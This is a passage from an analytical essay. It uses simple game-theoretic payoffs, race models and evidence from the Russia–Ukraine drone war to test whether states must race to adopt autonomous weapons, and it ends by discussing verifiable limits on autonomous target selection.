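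The size of the advantage multiplied by its duration matters more than the duration alone. If each month of lead were worth 0.5 instead of 2, a lag of a year would give a *b* of 6 and an *l* of 11, the same as in the three-month row. A small advantage that lasts a year can therefore be no more tempting than a large one that lasts three months.

In peacetime, a lead is also worth less, because it matters only if a war or a crisis happens while it lasts. If the chance of that were one in ten, a *b* of 12 would be worth 1.2. Some of *c* would shrink too, since most accidents happen when forces use their weapons, but the state would still have spent the money. The discount is smaller for a state that can choose when to fight, as Azerbaijan did when it attacked within months of buying its TB2s.

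Accidents can also hurt the rival, for instance if a malfunction starts a battle that neither government wanted. Suppose each state loses a further 4 whenever the other adopts. Neither state can avoid that loss by its own choice, so the incentives don't change, but each state now loses 12 instead of 8 when both adopt.

### Preparing to follow quickly

A state's third option is to develop and test the weapon, train people to use it and arrange for factories to build it, but not field it. Suppose the lag is six months, and this preparation costs 2 and cuts a state's own lag to one month. If both states prepare, whichever adopts first pays 8 for a lead worth 2, so neither has a reason to adopt first, and each has spent 2 instead of 8. If one state skipped the preparation to save money, its lag would return to six months, and its rival could again gain 4 by adopting.

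Jervis describes the same effect in general terms. A state that can survive being exploited for a while can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to choose at the same moment. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, which was in effect about the size of *l*. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

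Preparation has two weaknesses. A state that can follow its rival within a month can also deploy a weapon first, so the rival may see the preparations as a plan to attack. Preparing an army is also much harder than preparing engineers, as Ukraine's slow adoption of cable drones showed, so a laboratory prototype would do little to shorten the lag for a weapon that armies need in large numbers. However, a follower can learn from the leader's accidents and adopt a safer version, an advantage the calculation leaves out.

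### What race models assume about the prize

The best-known model of a race for a dangerous technology, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about AI in general. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care. The highest score wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

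Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, neither knows anything about anyone's skill, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. In the model, each team then takes half the possible care, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both take full care and the chance is zero. Surprisingly, teams in the model take the least risk when nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own.

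In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and the political scientist Robert Trager let the weaker state win sometimes, with a probability that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A performance lead of 0.5 gives the leader a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99 percent chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves the odds of winning. Knowing a rival's capability lowers the risk in less decisive races, because states with very different capabilities compete less hard, but raises it in highly decisive races between close rivals.

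In their model, "decisive" describes how likely the better developer is to get the technology first, whereas in debates about autonomous weapons it describes technology that wins wars. A race to copy a simple drone might be highly decisive in the model's sense even if the prize is small.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, lets the two states learn over time, so the laggard may catch up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up to use the risky technology. If enmity is high and the laggard is close behind, it takes safety risks for a chance at the lead. In this model too, the states compete for a lasting strategic advantage.

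All of these models assume a large prize for finishing first, so they can't be evidence that autonomous drones offer one. They are more useful for working out what happens if the prize shrinks. A state that can copy its rival within months loses little by coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity is then low, and in their two-team example the teams take full care when enmity is 0.5 or below.

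For drones, the most important assumption in Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model is that only the winner gets to use the technology, whereas Russia and Ukraine both field whatever they can build. In an extension of the model, the overall risk depends on both states' care, and each takes less care because it bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. That version seems closer to a war in which both sides test weapons on the battlefield.

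### Money, factories and organisation

In the table, both states have the same copying lag, but a state's lag depends heavily on what it can afford and how well it is organised. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training and operations. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing habits spreads quickly, while one that is expensive or threatens an army's most powerful officers spreads slowly.

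His main warning, drawn from the history of the aircraft carrier, is that adopting a technology first does not guarantee victory. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was so good at using battleships that it saw the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for their guns. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare, and Britain fell behind.

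Horowitz applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If military AI stays close to commercial AI, he expects it to spread quickly and give early adopters little advantage. If the most useful military applications come from secret defence research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, he expects early adopters to gain more and latecomers to suffer more. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it can improve many weapons without being one itself.

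So far, small drones fit the first future better, since both armies rely on commercial parts. Zagorodnyuk argues that the advantage comes from quickly turning combat experience into design changes. He describes Ukrainian brigades with their own repair shops and stocks of components, and some with informal research teams, while American manufacturers often control the software and maintenance data that soldiers would need to modify their equipment. If he is right, the United States could be slow to copy cheap drones despite its lead in AI.

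Suppose one state needs six months to copy its rival and the rival needs only one month. With the same formulas, the fast copier gains 12 by leading and loses 7 by trailing, so it would adopt to get ahead but not to avoid falling behind. The slow copier gains only 2 by leading and loses 17 by trailing, so it would adopt only to avoid falling behind. No outcome is stable, because one state would always prefer to change what it is doing. The slow copier could end this instability by improving its factories and training, which would shorten its lag and remove the fast copier's reason to go first.

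### Testing the weak and strong forms

The two forms of the adopt-or-lose premise depend on different parameters of the game. The weak form, that a force with no autonomy is at a disadvantage, only requires *l* to be above zero. To justify adoption, the disadvantage must also be greater than the cost. The strong form, that the first or fullest adopter wins, requires *b* to be far above *c*.

The answers also differ between kinds of autonomy. With terminal guidance a person still chooses the target, so *c* is little more than the price of a module. If *c* were 1 instead of 8, even a one-month lag would produce a prisoner's dilemma, and both states would adopt. But each would end up only 1 worse off, so nobody has much reason to prevent this race. Russia and Ukraine have both entered it. The weak form is probably true of terminal guidance, particularly for mid-range drones and for crews who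 can't use a cable.

Autonomous target selection has a higher *c*, because software can choose the wrong target. Its benefit is also harder to see, because it should be compared with a drone that already has terminal guidance. There is no published hit rate for either army's versions. Cables and satellite links also reduce *l*, the loss from going without autonomous target selection, but they may not always be available. An army that lost its satellite links in a war with a stronger power would face a larger *l* than Ukraine has. On current evidence, though, *l* could be larger or smaller than *c*, so the choice is either an assurance game or no race.

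The evidence for the strong form is weaker because autonomy's monthly gain seems small, both for a skilled crew's hit rate and for Ukraine's 2026 campaign. Copying is not always quick, though. Leads that depended on mass production lasted about a year in Ukraine, which would mean a prisoner's dilemma in the table if each month were worth 2. But no published case shows a lead in autonomy alone that was worth more than it cost, or one that decided a campaign.

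### Racing on belief alone

Governments act on the lag they expect, which may be very different from the true one. Suppose the lag is one month but both states believe it is six. Both will adopt and each will pay 8, even though going first would have brought a lead worth at most 2. Neither is likely to discover its mistake, because the other's adoption seems to confirm that it also thought the weapon valuable.

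Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of intercontinental missiles, boasting that factories were turning them out "like sausages". He hoped this would make the Americans give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned from intelligence that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, perhaps because factories, budgets and careers by then depended on the programme.

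Analysts can also create a race by leaving an option out. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, and recommended building, but left out the case where neither did. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum has a similar gap because it treats military AI as a race that someone must win.

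Beliefs matter even more in an assurance game, because a state must also estimate what its rival believes. A speech meant to get money from a legislature can persuade a foreign government that restraint is no longer safe. Vladimir Putin may have been addressing Russian students when he said in 2017 that the leader in AI would become "ruler of the world", but other governments had reason to take note.

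More information about the weapon would help. Trials that showed a small gain, for example, would lower *b* and *l* in both states' calculations. Information about the rival is riskier, because two states that discover the race is close may each decide to cut corners, as they do in the most decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues model. Ukraine regularly publishes successful strikes without counting failures, so the information other governments get about drones makes them look better than they are.

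### How governments have reacted to Ukraine

Ukraine has tried to increase its lead over Russia by sharing data. In March 2026, according to Dasdan, its defence ministry opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models, with the stated aim of making drones and other combat systems more autonomous. In terms of the game, Ukraine is trying to lengthen Russia's lag while shortening its partners'. This makes sense for a country that needs foreign money and engineers, but with each additional partner there is another place from which its combat video, probably its most durable advantage, could leak.

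Militaries outside Ukraine have moved money into autonomous systems, defences against drones and AI for command, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). The paper gives no totals, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending is new or how much pays for autonomy rather than for more piloted drones. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which Zagorodnyuk quotes, drew on Ukraine's experience to recommend uncrewed and autonomous systems "in high numbers" alongside a smaller number of expensive ones. Zagorodnyuk adds that some allies have already deployed Ukrainian methods of stopping drones to protect American bases in the Middle East.

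The countries supporting Russia are learning as well. Kempkey and colleagues report that China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones and that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shaheds. Russia uses Iranian designs in combat, and Iran applies the lessons to weapons it passes on to the Houthis and Hezbollah. These exchanges help several countries copy new weapons faster. Faster copying makes a lasting lead less likely, which should weaken the case for racing, but it also means more states and armed groups will have the weapons.

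Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely. The risk could rise if leaders came to believe that autonomous weapons favour the attacker, since each side would then fear being hit first if it waited. Faster weapons could also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Arms races have been linked to a higher risk of war mainly between existing rivals, and the United States and China are rivals.

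Kempkey and colleagues take three objections to this seriously. First, cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, which favours the defender. Second, the analyst Paul Scharre has argued that the competition is not an arms race, because spending on military AI is growing far more slowly than spending did in real arms races. Third, arms races do not reliably lead to war. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that racing will probably intensify and could plausibly raise the risk of a great-power war, but that any increase is "uncertain and possibly modest".

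The objection about defence matters most for the game. Jervis argued that cooperation is easier when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If drones mainly stop attacks, a state that falls behind is less likely to lose territory at once, so *l* is smaller and the state has more time to respond. Zagorodnyuk thinks the current changes favour the defender, unlike most earlier revolutions in warfare, but he doubts that this is permanent. Azerbaijan's success in 2020 shows how quickly the advantage could move to the attacker when the defender can't shoot drones down. The same drone that stops a tank can also attack a supply road 100 kilometres away, so drones don't meet Jervis's second condition. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) listed whether uses of AI such as drone swarms favour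 attack or defence among the most important open questions, and the war in Ukraine has answered it only for the drones of the past few years.

### The case for racing anyway

The best argument for racing requires only a small chance that a later system will be decisive, even if today's drones are not. Suppose the copying lag will probably be one month, but there is some chance of a breakthrough that takes the other side three years to copy. In the game, a three-year lead is worth 72 to the leader and means a loss of 77 for the other side. If the chance of a breakthrough is above about 1.4 percent, the average loss *l* rises above 8, and the game changes from one with no race to an assurance game. Above about 8.6 percent, the average gain *b* also exceeds 8, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government could therefore accept all the evidence from Ukraine and still rationally want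 to race.

The industrial revolution gave Europe an enormous lead that lasted for generations. According to CNAS (2021), Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790, and China had about a third. By 1900, Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. The countries that lost out could see the new machines for most of that time.

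More capable autonomous machines might also work very differently from the TFL-1, for example by planning a campaign, designing their own replacements or coordinating thousands of drones under jamming. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a University of Pennsylvania institute, covers a race to build AI with abilities as general as a person's. Its contributors disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before anyone succeeds, and evidence about FPV drones can't settle the question.

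Organisations also change slowly, and the Royal Navy's experience with carriers shows the risk of waiting too long. Zagorodnyuk concludes that waiting for agreement on doctrine "is not an option". An army that has never used autonomous weapons may not know which officers to promote, which of its habits will get soldiers killed, or what to train them in.

These arguments are serious, but they don't all support the same policy. The calculation assumes that the cost stays at 8 even if the breakthrough comes, but a system powerful enough to give a three-year lead could also cause far worse accidents. If the cost of adopting it were 80, neither *b* nor *l* would exceed *c* on average, however likely the breakthrough was. A government that expects a large advantage therefore also has to explain why it doesn't expect much worse accidents.

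The chance of a lasting lead is also a reason to buy something only if buying it makes that lead more likely. Europe's advantage in the nineteenth century came from its whole economy and grew over decades, so it is a better argument for investing in industry and research than for fielding a particular weapon early. Buying 100,000 guided drones today may do little to produce a lasting lead, especially if it takes money from laboratories that might produce one. Zagorodnyuk himself mainly wants armies to adapt faster and produce more. The carrier example likewise supports experimenting and training, which a government preparing to follow quickly would do anyway.

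If a future system could disable a rival's ability to respond, no amount of preparation would let the rival catch up, and *l* would be close to the loss of the state itself. A government that thinks such a system is likely has the strongest reason both to race and to want its rivals to stop.

### What follows for agreements on limits

An agreement plays a different role in each game. If there is no race, states give up nothing by signing, and a treaty mainly protects them against a future government that misjudges the weapon. In an assurance game, neither state wants to cheat if the other complies, but each needs good reason to believe that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state wants to cheat even if the other complies, so the agreement needs inspections and a credible punishment. People who say that limits on autonomous weapons are impossible because "the other side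 will build them anyway" are assuming a prisoner's dilemma, or an assurance game without any trust.

Dasdan thinks the race for advanced AI is probably a prisoner's dilemma, but he acknowledges that another formal model produces a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions and an assurance game under others. He also doesn't claim that Russia and Ukraine would both gain from a limit on drones, because a limit during a war may help one side more than the other. States that are still at peace, including the United States and China, are more promising candidates for a limit.

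Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. If the lag is six months and inspectors can give three months' warning, a state that cheats leads for only three months. In the example, that turns its gain of 4 into a loss of 2, and any warning of more than two months would be enough to make cheating a loss. Warning is also worth more to a state that has prepared to follow, so inspections and preparation support each other.

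Limits on autonomy would be hard to verify, however. Inspectors can see factories and drones, but Dasdan points out that they would also have to inspect software, which adversaries have reason not to share. A drone with a camera, a computer and terminal guidance might need only new code to choose its own targets, so inspectors could not tell from a count of drones what they would do in a war. An agreement might therefore have to limit things that inspectors can see, such as large stocks of drones with no radio link. Easy code changes also shorten the lag, because a rival with similar drones could respond with its own update.

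A leading state could also agree to share discoveries with a rival that gives up one dangerous technology in return. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), such a pact can work without an outside enforcer, because each side loses something by breaking it. When the prize for leading is high, though, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of gap between the rivals. Governments that exaggerate the prize therefore make agreements harder to reach.

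Any limit should probably exempt terminal guidance, since both armies already use it. Limiting autonomous target selection would be more useful, because its extra military gain is unproven and its risk to civilians is higher. Ukraine's rules already set roughly this limit. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), the defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack, and states at the United Nations are negotiating possible rules but have not agreed on a binding treaty.

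A country fighting for survival is keeping such a rule. This is some evidence that holding back is less of a disadvantage than the adopt-or-lose premise implies, although outsiders can't check how strictly the country's units follow the rule. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that operators are under such pressure to defer to the machine that human control is an illusion. He also said that a state facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". If he is right, rules made before a war will hold during it only where breaking them brings little advantage.
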